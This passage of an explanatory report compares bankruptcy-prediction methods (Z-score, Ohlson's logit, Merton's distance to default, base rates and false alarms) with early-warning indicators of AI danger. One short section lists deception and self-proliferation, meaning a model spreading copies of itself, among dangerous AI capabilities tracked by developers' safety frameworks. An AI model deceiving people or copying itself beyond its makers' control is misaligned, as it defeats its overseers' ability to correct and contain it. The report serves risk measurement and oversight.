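# What corporate bankruptcy prediction research teaches about leading indicators of AI danger

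## What a warning is and how it is scored

Bankruptcy prediction is a branch of finance and accounting research that forecasts which companies will fail, using evidence available beforehand. Its modern statistical form dates from the late 1960s, when William Beaver and Edward Altman compared the accounts of failed firms with those of survivors. Researchers have since tested share prices, auditors' opinions and managers' own words as predictors. Companies fail every year and courts record the dates, so anyone can check a new signal against what happened next.

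Governments, researchers and some AI companies also want advance warning that a model is gaining abilities that could contribute to severe harm, or that its developer is growing careless. They have very few outcomes to check their signals against. Sixty years of bankruptcy research may help, less for its particular financial ratios than for what researchers learned about testing warnings, including how good-looking results can mislead. The comparison is of methods, so it can be useful even if AI danger does not behave like insolvency.

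### Distress, default and bankruptcy

Trouble at a company usually comes in stages, which everyday language blurs. *Corporate Financial Distress, Restructuring, and Bankruptcy* (Altman, Hotchkiss and Wang, 2019) distinguishes between them. A firm in *financial distress* has too little cash coming in to meet its debts, though its products may sell well. *Economic distress* is the deeper problem of a business model that cannot sustain itself, and many troubled firms have both. *Default* is a breach of the firm's contract with a lender. The firm may have missed an interest payment, usually after a 30-day grace period, or broken a condition of the loan, such as a limit on its debt ratio. Lenders often respond to the second, milder kind of default by renegotiating. *Bankruptcy* begins when the firm enters court-supervised proceedings. In the United States, the firm either liquidates under Chapter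 7 of the Bankruptcy Code or reorganises under Chapter 11, after which it may carry on.

A firm can be in distress for years without defaulting, and can default without going to court. So a forecaster has to choose which event to forecast, and the choice changes how many events there are. *In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) uses two definitions for US listed companies. The narrow one covers only bankruptcy filings. The broad one, "failure", adds companies delisted for financial reasons and companies that a rating agency had downgraded to D, for default. The two counts are almost identical through the 1970s, but in 1998 there were 49 bankruptcies and 150 failures.

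Even a simple count of bankruptcy filings depends on the size cutoff. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress Midyear 2025* (2025) reports 59 filings in the first half of 2025 by companies with more than $100 million in assets. According to CFO Dive (2026), S&P Global counted 371 "larger" corporate bankruptcies in the same six months, evidently using a lower cutoff.

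Creditors wanted forecasts long before statisticians offered any. According to Altman's *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (2000), the forerunner of the credit-reporting firm Dun & Bradstreet opened in Cincinnati in 1849 to investigate the creditworthiness of merchants. By the 1930s researchers were publishing formal studies of the signs of business failure. An early warning lets a lender refuse the loan, charge more for it or demand security, instead of waiting with other claimants after the borrower files for bankruptcy. In 2009 American companies defaulted on nearly $124 billion of high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier borrowers, which was 10.7% of all such bonds outstanding. Companies with large reported assets can fail too. The telecoms company WorldCom had about $104 billion of assets on its books when it filed in 2002, though Altman and colleagues think their market value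 was probably less than a fifth of that.

### Early enough to act on

A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes early enough for someone to act on it before a harmful event. A *lagging indicator* changes only as the event happens or afterwards; the extreme case is the bankruptcy filing itself. *Lead time* is the time from when a warning becomes available to its user until the event.

The words "available to its user" matter because companies publish their accounts some time after the date on them. Campbell and colleagues therefore shift all their accounting data by two months, so that their model uses only figures an investor could already have seen. In Altman's original 1968 study, the last accounts before bankruptcy had an average lead time of about seven and a half months. If that is counted from the date on the accounts, a similar delay would leave a creditor about five and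 a half months. That is plenty of time for a supplier, who can stop shipping goods immediately, but a bank that has already paid out a five-year loan can do much less with it.

Forecasts also tend to get easier, but less useful, as the event gets closer. A company's share return over the past month strongly predicts bankruptcy in the next month, but Campbell and colleagues compare this to predicting a heart attack by watching someone fall to the floor clutching his chest. A study therefore needs to report how early a signal came as well as how often it was right.

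### Misses, false alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

A *miss* is an event that happened without a warning. A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by an event within the stated period. If a test flags a firm in January 2005 and the firm fails in 2007, the warning is a false alarm for a one-year forecast but correct for a three-year one.

Statisticians number the two errors, but the numbering varies between fields. Beaver and Altman call a missed failure a "Type I" error and a false alarm a "Type II" error. This matches Altman's tables, where bankrupt firms are group 1 and survivors are group 2. Researchers who study auditors usually do the reverse, so their Type I error is an auditor's published doubt about a client that then survives. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will mistake "a Type I rate of 6%" for a false alarm rate when it is a miss rate, or the reverse.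 From here on, this report uses "miss" and "false alarm" instead.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 firms will fail within a year. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the event happens in a given period, is then 1%. A test that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the survivors gives 90 correct warnings and misses 10 failures. It also gives 990 false alarms, because there are 9,900 survivors. The test's *precision*, the share of its warnings that the event follows, is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%.

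In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of failures that the test catches and *f* the share of survivors that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. To reach a precision of even one half in the example, the test would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 survivors instead of 1 in 10, while still catching 90 of the failures.

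Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The test classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 firms correctly, so it is 90% accurate, but never issuing a warning would be 99% accurate.

The test is still useful. A flagged firm is about eight times as likely to fail as the average firm, and only about 1 in 900 unflagged firms fails. Whether a precision of 8.3% is good enough depends on what the user does with a flag. A lender who closely reads the accounts of only the 1,080 flagged firms, instead of all 10,000, avoids most of the work and misses few of the failures. But calling in every flagged loan would mean calling in the loans of 990 sound firms. Since there are eleven false alarms for each correct warning, acting on every flag is justified only if the benefit of catching one failure is more than eleven times the harm of a false alarm.

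Most real tests produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. A cut-off that triggers warnings more easily catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of failures caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a test that perfectly separates failures from survivors. The curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so when failures are rare, a test can have an excellent ROC curve and still produce mostly false alarms.

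### How often companies fail

The invented 1% is close to real bankruptcy rates. Campbell and colleagues, whose data on US listed firms run from 1963 to 1998, found no bankruptcies in 1963, and none from 1967 to 1969 among 1,600 to 1,900 firms. The rate then rose to a peak of 1.53% in 1986, when 95 of 6,208 firms filed, and fell back to 0.5% by 1998. The three years without a bankruptcy were therefore poor evidence about the next twenty. Campbell and colleagues attribute some of the movement to changes in bankruptcy law in the 1970s and the spread of junk bonds in the 1980s, neither of which shows up in any single firm's accounts.

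The rate also depends on which companies a study includes. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) separates borrowers the agency considers safe ("investment grade") from the rest ("speculative grade"). *From Numbers to Words* (2024) uses the annual reports of US companies and marks those published in the year before a bankruptcy. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) uses about a million financial statements from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy* (2022) covers US listed firms from 1969 to 2019. The last column below applies the invented test, with its 90% and 10%, to each group.

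| Group and event | Source | Base rate | Precision of the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade borrowers, default, 1986 | S&P Global Ratings | 0.15% | 1.3% |
| Central European firms, bankruptcy one year ahead | *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* | 0.31% | 2.7% |
| US annual reports, bankruptcy within a year | *From Numbers to Words* | 0.78% | 6.6% |
| US listed firms, bankruptcy, 1986 | Campbell and colleagues | 1.53% | 12% |
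| US listed firms with debt, bankruptcy, 1969–2019 | *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy* | 1.97% | 15% |
| US listed firms, broad "failure", 2001 | Campbell and colleagues | 3.67% | 26% |
| Speculative-grade borrowers, default, 1986 | S&P Global Ratings | 5.73% | 35% |

The fifty-year average in the table is higher than the worst single year in Campbell's bankruptcy series, probably because the newer sample excludes firms without debt and includes the crashes of 1999–2001 and 2007–2009. The last column shows that the same test's warnings go from almost always wrong to right about a third of the time as failures become more common. In a sample like Altman's of 1968, with 33 bankrupt firms and 33 survivors, its precision would be 90%.

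### What an AI indicator might warn of

Two different things could go wrong at an AI developer, and they call for different signals.

One is that a model acquires a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as expert-level hacking or help with biological weapons. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a longer list that includes deception, political strategy and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). It counts mass harm caused by malicious users, by systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, or by malfunctions.

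The other is *safety decline*, a weakening of a developer's testing, safeguards, staffing or candour relative to its earlier practice or its commitments. Either can occur without the other. For example, a careful company may build a very dangerous model.

Most existing warning systems track capabilities. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to the results. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the last of which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes Google DeepMind's plan for "early warning evaluations"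 with an alert that goes off when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This alert is a leading indicator in the strict sense, with a lead time meant to cover the gap between rounds. The same assessment faults the framework for tracking little besides capabilities. It also finds no mention of anyone whose job is to challenge management on decisions about risk, an omission that concerns the company's conduct rather than its models' capabilities.

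A capability threshold is more like a side-condition in a loan than a bankruptcy. Crossing it harms nobody by itself, and it is set in advance to force a decision while there is still time. But a loan condition is in a contract that the lender can enforce, whereas a developer writes its own thresholds. There is also disagreement about how strong the response should be when an indicator moves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response, and says they are useful for giving decision-makers a shared vocabulary and a structure for continuing assessment. The invented test partly supports that advice, since an automatic response to its warnings would be mistaken eleven times in twelve. The objection is much weaker if the response is only a closer look.

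Bankruptcy is a useful comparison because creditors have long been in the position that governments and the public are now in with AI developers. They judge an organisation from outside, largely on information it produces, and they need to act before a rare and expensive event. They have also recorded the outcomes, which let Campbell and colleagues fit their model to about 800 bankruptcies and 1,600 failures in 1.7 million monthly observations of firms.

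Nobody has a list like that for AI catastrophes, which is the main difficulty. Researchers rely on expert judgement instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, which gathers and refines opinions over several rounds. One comment in it describes dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk, while another claims they have already done severe harm. Bankruptcy researchers can settle such a disagreement by agreeing on a definition and counting cases. AI researchers have almost no catastrophes to count, so nobody can yet calculate the base rate, or the precision of any warning, which depends on the base rate.

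## What studies of company accounts found

William Beaver's *Financial Ratios as Predictors of Failure* (1966) paired each of 79 failed American firms with a surviving firm of similar size in the same industry and calculated 30 ratios for the firms over the five years before failure.

Beaver pictured a firm as a reservoir of cash, which income fills and bills drain. The most accurate ratio fits that picture, because it is a year's cash flow (roughly, profit with depreciation added back) divided by total debt, or the share of its debt a firm could repay from one year's cash flow. It misclassified 13% of the firms one year before failure and 22% five years before, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

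The 13% is an average of two error rates. The ratio missed 22% of the failures but wrongly flagged only 5% of the survivors. If 1% of firms fail in a year, a test with those error rates has a precision of about 14%. The invented test described earlier caught more failures, but its precision was only 8.3% because it raised twice as many false alarms.

### The Z-score

Financial ratios can point to different conclusions about the same firm, as when it is losing money but has plenty of cash. Altman's Z-score, published in 1968, combines several weighted ratios into one score. The sample was 33 manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965, paired by industry and size with 33 survivors. Altman started with 22 ratios and used many computer runs and some personal judgement to choose the five that predicted bankruptcy best as a set, which were not the five best individual predictors.

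The weights come from *discriminant analysis*. This method gives each firm a score, Z = w₁X₁ + … + w₅X₅, and chooses the weights that make the following fraction as large as possible:

(mean Z of survivors − mean Z of bankrupt firms)² / variance of Z within the groups.

A large value means that the two groups' average scores are far apart relative to the spread of scores within each group. If the ratios were uncorrelated, each one's weight would be proportional to the difference between the groups' averages on that ratio, divided by the ratio's variance. But the ratios are correlated, and the method accounts for this, so a ratio that hardly differs between the groups can get a large weight if it cancels out variation in the other ratios that is unrelated to failure. Sales divided by assets, for example, fails a significance test on its own but makes the second-largest contribution to the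 score's power to separate the groups.

In its usual rounded form the result is

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅.

The table gives the average of each ratio in the two original groups, and works out the score for an invented firm.

| Ratio | Average, bankrupt firms | Average, survivors | Example firm | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁: working capital / total assets | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
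| X₂: retained earnings / total assets | −0.63 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| X₃: earnings before interest and taxes / total assets | −0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| X₄: market value of shares / total liabilities | 0.40 | 2.48 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| X₅: sales / total assets | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 1.200 |
| **Z** | | | | **2.175** |

Working capital is a firm's cash and other short-term assets minus what it must pay within a year. Retained earnings are all the profits that the firm has kept since it began, less its losses, so X₂ counts against young firms. Altman defends this because young firms fail more often. About half of the American firms that failed in 1993 were in their first five years. X₃ measures what the assets earn before interest and taxes. X₄ shows how far the assets could fall in value before the debts exceeded them. If a firm has shares worth $1,000 and debts of $500, its assets could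 lose two thirds of their value before reaching that point.

In the original sample, every firm that scored below 1.81 had gone bankrupt and every firm above 2.99 had survived. The grey zone between those scores contained both kinds. A single cutoff of 2.675 misclassified the fewest firms. The example firm scored 2.175, which puts it in the grey zone but on the bankrupt side of the cutoff. Its score is far from both groups' averages, which were −0.29 for the bankrupt firms and 5.02 for the survivors.

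If the example firm's share price doubled, Z would rise to 2.655, almost to the cutoff, without any change in the business. According to Altman, the average Z-score of US industrial firms had been 4 to 5 for twenty years and reached almost 10 in 1999, mostly because share prices had soared in the boom of the late 1990s. *Estimating the Probability of Bankruptcy* (Lui, 2002) gives the example of Exodus Communications, an internet company whose shares had traded at $50 to $70 not long before it went bankrupt. Its last Z-score before bankruptcy would probably have looked healthy.

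### How early the warning came

The Z-score caught 31 of the 33 failures (94%) when applied to the last accounts before bankruptcy, and fewer when applied to older accounts. Altman kept testing the score on new groups of failed firms until 1999. In 1977, he built a successor, ZETA, with Robert Haldeman and Paul Narayanan, using 53 larger bankrupt firms and 58 survivors. The table shows the share of failures each test caught, using the 2.67 cutoff for the Z-score.

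| Accounts before failure | Z-score, original firms | Z-score, failures of 1969–75 | Z-score, failures of 1976–95 | Z-score, defaults of 1997–99 | ZETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 94% | 82% | 85% | 94% | 96% |
| 2nd last | 72% | 68% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| 3rd last | 48% | – | – | – | 75% |
| 4th last | 29% | – | – | – | 68% |
| 5th last | 36% | – | – | – | 70% |

The last two figures for the original firms probably come from 8 of 28 firms and 9 of 25, so the score's apparent recovery at the greater distance from bankruptcy is a difference of one company. The earlier fall is real, and the ratios help to explain it. Most of them deteriorated most sharply between the third and the second year before bankruptcy. There is little to detect before then, so a test that relies on them can't give much more than two years' notice.

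ZETA seems to have given much longer notice, partly because it measured firms better and partly because it was tested on different firms. It includes the stability of a firm's earnings over five to ten years and treats long leases as debts. But when Altman and colleagues ran the old Z-score, with its 1968 weights, on the ZETA firms, it also did better, catching 56% of failures five years ahead, compared with 36% for the original firms. Larger firms may decline more slowly, or their accounts may show the decline sooner. Either way, an indicator's lead time depends partly on the cases used to test it.

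### False alarms among ordinary firms

The later tests in that table show that the Z-score still predicted failures thirty years after its invention. Because they include only firms that failed, they can't show how many sound firms it wrongly flagged.

In the original sample, the score wrongly flagged one of 33 survivors, or 3%, but with so few firms the true rate could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 16%. Altman then ran a harder test on 66 manufacturers that had made losses in 1958 or 1961 and survived. The score flagged 14 of them, or 21%. By the 1990s, 15 to 20% of all US manufacturers in the standard database of listed companies scored below 1.81, and Altman was recommending this lower cutoff as more realistic.

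If 1% of firms fail within a year and the lower cutoff catches 84% of them, as it did in 1997–99, it would correctly flag 84 out of 10,000 firms. But it would flag 1,500 to 2,000 firms in total, so only about 4 to 6% of the flagged firms would fail within the year. At the original error rates, the figure would be 24%.

The Z-score was less accurate on more recent data. Oberhößel's (2026) master's thesis, *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods*, applied the original formula to US listed companies from 1998 to 2022. The test used 148 annual observations of firms about to go bankrupt and 2,960 of other firms. At the lower cutoff, the Z-score missed 31% of the bankruptcies and wrongly flagged 40% of the other firms. At the higher cutoff, it missed 23% of the bankruptcies but wrongly flagged more than half of the other firms. The table adjusts all these results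 to a bankruptcy rate of 1%.

| Test | Failures caught | Survivors wrongly flagged | Precision if 1% of firms fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow to total debt, 79 pairs | 78% | 5% | 14% |
| Z-score, original 33 pairs, cutoff 2.675 | 94% | 3% | 24% |
| Z-score, listed manufacturers in the 1990s, cutoff 1.81 | 84% | 15–20% of all firms | 4–6% |
| Z-score, US listed firms 1998–2022, cutoff 1.81 | 69% | 40% | 1.7% |
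| Z-score, US listed firms 1998–2022, cutoff 2.675 | 77% | 52% | 1.5% |

If 1% of all companies fail and 1.7% of flagged companies do, the flag provides some information, but not much. The ratios became less useful mostly because sound companies changed. Retained earnings averaged 36% of assets among the survivors in Altman's sample and minus 341% among those in Oberhößel's. Small companies with huge accumulated losses must have pulled the second average down that far. An unprofitable listed company used to be a company in trouble, but now it may be a young one that investors are happy to finance. Ratios may also have become less useful for other reasons, including changes in how companies report.

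Oberhößel also tried to improve the old models by re-estimating their weights on modern data. This didn't help the original Z-score. For a later four-ratio version, which drops sales, the average of the two error rates fell only from 35.4% to 35.2%. The updated models did about as well around the dot-com bust and the financial crisis of 2007–09 as at other times, and their accuracy varied more between industries. But only 21 of the bankruptcies fell in the first crisis and 56 in the second, so this is weak evidence that the models stay accurate in a crisis.

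A model can become outdated in far less than fifty years. Lui cites Yaw Mensah, who in 1984 fitted separate models to four short periods between 1972 and 1980 and found that their accuracy and structure changed from one period to the next.

### Why the early results looked so good

One reason is *search bias*. Anyone who tries many signals on the same few cases will find some that fit by luck. There are 26,334 ways to choose five ratios from 22. Even if each of the 22 had been no better than a coin toss, the best single ratio would typically have classified about 62% of the 66 firms correctly. Testing the chosen signal on cases that were not used to choose it removes this bias.

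Altman checked for search bias in two ways. He estimated the weights on part of the sample and classified the rest, and then he tested the score on 25 new bankrupt firms, 24 of which it classified correctly. Search bias therefore explains little of the Z-score's success in catching failures. It is harder to rule out in smaller studies. Lui tested the Z-score on 30 bankrupt telecoms firms and 30 others in 2002, and it classified 92% of them correctly. But Lui had first moved the cutoff to 0.5, the value that best separated those same 60 firms, so someone using the published cutoffs beforehand would not have had that result.

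Models fitted to matched samples also give probabilities of bankruptcy that are much too high. *On Unbalanced Sampling in Bankruptcy Prediction* (Gruszczyński, 2019) uses the example of a population of 100,000 companies, of which 60 go bankrupt. If a researcher takes all 60 and adds 60 survivors, half of the firms in the sample fail, compared with 0.06% of the population.

A researcher who knows the true base rate can correct the model's odds of failure by dividing them by 99,940/60, or about 1,666. The odds are too high by that factor because the sample includes every bankrupt firm but only one survivor in 1,666. In a model that works with the logarithm of the odds, this correction means subtracting ln 1,666 = 7.42 from the constant term. If the matched model gives a firm a 90% probability of failure, its odds are 9 to 1. After the correction they are 0.0054 to 1, a probability of about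 half of one per cent.

Mark Zmijewski used simulations to examine these distortions in 1984. According to Gruszczyński's summary, oversampling failed firms biased the probabilities for individual firms, and the bias shrank as the sample's mix of firms approached the population's. The oversampling did not seem to affect overall classification rates. A model built on such a sample may therefore still rank firms from weak to strong, but it can't be relied on to show how likely a particular firm is to fail, or what share of the flagged firms will.

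Zmijewski also studied the bias that arises when researchers leave out firms with incomplete data. The database in Oberhößel's thesis held 526 bankruptcies for the period, but only 377 of the firms had all the necessary figures and a set of accounts from the year before, so more than a quarter of the failures were excluded before testing began. If the firms in the deepest trouble are the ones that stop publishing accounts, a test on the rest will make the model look more accurate than it is.

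Ohlson (1980), in *Financial Ratios and the Probabilistic Prediction of Bankruptcy*, abandoned matching and compared 105 bankrupt firms with 2,058 others. Matching firms by size and industry prevents researchers from using either as a predictor. Firm size was one of the main predictors in Ohlson's sample, with smaller firms more likely to fail.

Ohlson took the accounts from reports that show when the public received them, which revealed that some earlier studies had "predicted" bankruptcies from accounts published after the bankruptcy. For example, a company might close its books on 31 December, file for bankruptcy in February and publish its accounts in April. Those accounts carry a date before the bankruptcy, so a researcher looking back through a database will count them as an early warning. But the people who prepared them already knew about the bankruptcy and may have written down the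 firm's assets because of it.

### From a score to a decision

Ohlson's model gives a probability instead of a bare score. It adds up nine weighted measures of a firm's size, debts, profits and liquid assets to get a number O, and converts this into a probability with the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−O)).

This form of model, *logistic regression*, is still the standard point of comparison. Acting on its probabilities requires a cutoff, and a cutoff chosen for one set of firms doesn't transfer well to another. In Ohlson's own data, a cutoff of 0.038 minimized the sum of the two error rates. When Oberhößel applied it to modern firms, it missed only 2.7% of the bankruptcies but wrongly flagged 84.3% of the other firms. Raising the cutoff to 0.6, with the 1980 weights unchanged, resulted in 29.7% of bankruptcies being missed and 39.4% of other firms being wrongly flagged. Re-estimating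 the weights as well reduced the average of the two error rates from 34.6% to 30.4%, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from changing the cutoff.

Ohlson also questioned why anyone should forecast a yes-or-no event at all. Hardly any real decision depends only on whether a firm goes bankrupt. A lender cares about how much money will come back, and when. Altman reports that by the time firms emerged from Chapter 11, holders of their best-protected bonds had recovered about 101% of face value on average, and holders of their ordinary subordinated bonds about 32%. For the first group, the bankruptcy was mainly a delay. A model that forecasts only the filing does not distinguish between these outcomes.

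One practical answer is to keep the probability and let each user supply the costs. Suppose a firm will fail with probability p. A lender who refuses the loan gives up C_false if the firm would have survived, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C_false. A lender who grants it loses C_miss if the firm fails, so the expected cost of lending is p × C_miss. Refusing is cheaper when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

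p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Altman and colleagues estimated the costs of misses and false alarms for ZETA, apparently the first such estimates for a bankruptcy model. They used the annual reports of 26 of the largest US banks and a questionnaire answered by 33 smaller ones. They concluded that a bank lost about 70% of an unsecured loan that went bad. Wrongly refusing a loan cost about 2% of the loan, the difference between the interest the bank would have earned and what it could earn elsewhere. A miss therefore cost 35 times as much as a false alarm, so a bank should refuse a loan if the firm's chance of failing is above 0.02 / 0.72, or 2.8%.

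The 2% estimate is less certain than the 70% estimate. If the bank has an equally risky borrower waiting, refusing the first one costs almost nothing and the threshold falls towards zero. If its only alternative is government bonds, the cost might be 4% and the threshold 5.4%. The 70% leaves out legal fees and staff time, and including them would lower the threshold a little.

In the 1990s, about 4 to 6% of the firms the Z-score flagged would fail within a year, so there were about twenty false alarms for every correct warning. A bank with ZETA's costs would still have gained on average by refusing to lend to any of the flagged firms. If only 1.7% failed, as Oberhößel's error rates imply, it would have lost on average by refusing them all.

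The same reasoning set ZETA's own cutoff. A score of zero was the right dividing line if failure was as common as survival and the two errors cost the same. Both assumptions are badly wrong. Altman and colleagues put the base rate at 2%, which makes survival 49 times as common as failure, and a miss costs 35 times as much as a false alarm. But the two mistakes push in opposite directions and almost cancel. The corrected cutoff is

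ln[(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.98 × 0.02)] = ln 0.714 = −0.34.

In the original sample, this small shift raised the misses from two to four and cut the false alarms from six to four. The shift could be large for users whose misses and false alarms have different costs. A fund manager who sells a sound company's shares because of a false alarm loses little, since the manager can buy another company's shares. But holding shares in a firm that fails may bring lawsuits as well as losses, so the manager should act on a much weaker warning than a bank should.

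### When people act on the warning

Whether a firm fails can depend on whether anyone is watching it. Everything above assumes that it doesn't, but Beaver recognized the problem in 1966 and gave two warnings about it.

The first concerns rescued firms. If a manager or banker sees a bad ratio and rescues the firm, it never enters the sample of failures. Suppose a ratio flags 80 of 100 firms that are heading for failure, and creditors act on the flags and save 40. Of the 60 firms that still fail, the ratio had flagged 40, so a researcher who arrives later concludes that it catches 67% of failures, when it caught 80%. The researcher also counts the 40 rescued firms as false alarms, so the more rescues a ratio prompts, the less accurate it appears.

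A ratio can also look like a better predictor than it is because lenders act on it. If they withdraw credit when the ratio falls, the firm may fail because of the withdrawal, and the failure then looks like a successful prediction.

Researchers can't separate the two effects using accounts alone, because both leave only a ratio and an outcome, but they can look for rescues. The ZETA sample of "bankrupt" firms includes five that never filed a petition, because the government supported them, a merger absorbed them or their banks took over. Counting these firms as failures partly addresses Beaver's first warning, though it catches only rescues that outsiders can notice. Any warning that people take seriously will have this problem, whether it concerns a company's debts or an AI model's capabilities, because successful prevention looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

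### What newer methods add

Discriminant analysis and logistic regression add up weighted financial ratios. Machine-learning methods can find more complicated patterns, such as high debt being dangerous only when profits are unstable, but these patterns may not improve predictions for years outside the training data.

*Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (Rech, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Chinese listed companies. The researchers trained six models to predict, two years ahead, whether a company would receive an official "special treatment" label, which mostly follows two successive years of losses. They trained the models on data up to 2022 and tested them on 2023. Given only the five Z-score ratios, logistic regression had an area under the ROC curve of 0.875. The five machine-learning methods, which included random forests and a neural network, scored between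 0.860 and 0.870.

The order changed in other test years. A random forest led logistic regression by 0.893 to 0.872 in 2021, and the best machine-learning method led it by 0.846 to 0.830 in 2022. These results suggest that, given the same five ratios, the newer methods add a little in some years and nothing in others. The test year seems to matter more than the choice of method, since every model with available results did worse in 2022 than in 2021.

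False alarms were common here too. In 2023, only 51 of 3,884 companies received the label. Logistic regression correctly flagged about 36 of them on average and wrongly flagged about 510 others, so its precision was 6.6%, about five times the base rate. The other methods did no better with those ratios.

Rech and colleagues also varied how much history the models learned from, starting with all the data since 2009 and dropping the oldest year each time. The models did best when trained on only 2021 and 2022, and worst when trained on only 2022. This fits the other evidence that models become less accurate as they age. But the two-year window was the best of 14 compared on the test year, which is another form of search bias, because nobody could have known in 2022 which window would do best.

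New information seems to help more than new methods. In *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added the wording of annual reports to a logistic regression on five accounting measures. Their data cover 40,475 reports by US companies for 2010 to 2021, 128 of which were followed by bankruptcy within a year. They sorted phrases that suggest trouble into five groups, such as shortage of cash, trouble with lenders and loss of customers. Within each group, a severe phrase ("unable to meet obligations") adds four points, a moderate one two and a mild one one, while a reassuring phrase subtracts one and a half. Each phrase counts at most three times per report, so that boilerplate doesn't dominate the score. Each group's points are converted to a score from 0 to 100 that rises more slowly as points accumulate, and the final score is the average of the five.

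The accounting measures alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.832 on reports held back for testing. Adding a general dictionary of negative and uncertain words raised it to 0.860, and adding the list of distress phrases raised it to 0.902. The tenth of reports rated riskiest contained 22 of the 34 bankruptcies in the test, up from 15. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few bankruptcies. The gain was smaller but still clear in a tougher test, where the models were trained on earlier years and applied to later ones. The area rose from 0.842 to 0.888, and the riskiest tenth contained 69.9% of the bankruptcies instead of 54.5%.

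The text helped less when Zhang and colleagues tried to predict bankruptcy within two years. Again on later data, it raised the score from 0.827 to 0.855. Removing bankruptcies in the first 30 days after the report made little difference to the gain, so the phrases do more than identify firms that are about to file for bankruptcy.

Even the better model would raise far more false alarms than correct warnings, because only 0.32% of the reports came before a bankruptcy. At that rate, about 2.2% of the companies it ranked in the riskiest tenth would go bankrupt within the year, compared with 1.7% using accounts alone. Some of this improvement may come from auditors' judgments. The list of severe phrases includes "substantial doubt" and "going concern", the standard terms auditors use when they doubt that a company will survive. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that managers write,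 but managers often repeat what the auditor has told them in those sections.

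## What market prices add

Companies publish accounts only a few times a year, and the figures describe what has already happened. Share prices change every trading day and depend on what investors expect, so they should fall earlier if investors notice trouble before it reaches the accounts. Share prices do improve forecasts of failure, but accuracy still drops quickly as the time before failure increases, and prices can mislead in ways that accounts don't.

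### Shares as an option on the firm

In 1974 the economist Robert Merton published a method for working out the risk in a company's debt from the value of its shares. It treats shares as a *call option* on the company's assets, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy them at a fixed price.

Suppose a firm must repay $75 million in a year. If its assets are then worth $100 million, the shareholders repay the debt and keep $25 million. If the assets are worth $60 million, the shareholders are better off defaulting. The lenders then take the assets and lose $15 million, while the shareholders lose nothing beyond their shares. The shareholders are in the same position as someone who may buy the assets from the lenders for $75 million but doesn't have to.

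The option-pricing formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Merton published in 1973 therefore also links the value of a firm's shares to the value of its assets. Subtracting the value of the shares from the value of the assets gives the value of the debt, as Merton told Mitchell (2004) in *Model Mind*. By the same reasoning, a firm whose assets are worth less than its debts can still have a share price above zero, because the assets might recover before the debt falls due and investors will pay something for that chance.

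Options traders adopted the 1973 formula within two years, but few lenders used the debt model until the late 1990s. Carr (2006), in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*, suggests that the debt model's assumptions were too simple. In the model, a firm has a single debt with no interest payments and can default only on the day that debt falls due. The value of its assets also moves without sudden jumps, so in the model a firm that looks healthy today has almost no chance of failing next month. Merton's students and others found in 1984 that the model overvalued short-term corporate debt, perhaps partly because it left out jumps.

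### Distance to default

KMV, a company founded in San Francisco in 1989, turned Merton's idea into a product for banks. Its central measure is the *distance to default*, the number of standard deviations by which a firm's asset value exceeds the level of debt at which it would default.

*Portfolio Management of Default Risk* (Kealhofer and Bohn, 1993), KMV's own account of its method, gives the example of a firm with assets of $150 million and debts of $75 million due in a year. The assets' value has a volatility of 17% a year, so one standard deviation is about $25 million. The assets would have to lose $75 million, or three standard deviations, before the firm defaulted.

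The probability of such a fall is harder to estimate. Kealhofer and Bohn give 0.3%, the chance that a normally distributed quantity moves at least three standard deviations in either direction. The chance of a fall alone is half that. If asset values instead follow the lognormal distribution that Merton's model assumes, the chance is about 0.003%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, and extreme changes are rarely observed. KMV instead used the past default rate of firms at each distance to default as the probability.

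The calculation also needs two numbers that nobody can look up, the market value of a firm's assets and its volatility. Investors trade the shares, but much of the debt consists of bank loans that never trade. KMV worked backwards from the shares. In the notation of Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, the option formula is

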